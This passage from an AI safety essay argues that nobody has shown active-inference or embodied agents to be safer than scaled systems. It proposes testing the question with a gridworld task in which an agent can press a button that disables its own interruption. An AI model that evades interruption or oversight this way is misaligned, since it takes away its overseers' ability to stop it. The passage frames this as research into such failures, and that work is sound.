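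These failures show that developers have not solved alignment for scaled systems, but not that active-inference or embodied agents would behave better. AXIOM plays simple games and has no means of attacking a company's computers, so the fact that it has never done so is little evidence that its design is safer. An agent of any design that became as good as scaled systems at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal could also find harmful ones.

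No published experiment appears to compare the safety of a scaled system with that of a first-principles or embodied alternative of similar ability, but researchers could already run a small one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, presents a set of simple simulated worlds for AI safety research. In one of them, an agent may be stopped on the way to its goal, but it can press a button that disables the interruption. Researchers could give an active-inference agent and a deep-learning agent this task, train both until they reached the goal equally often, and count how many times each pressed the button.
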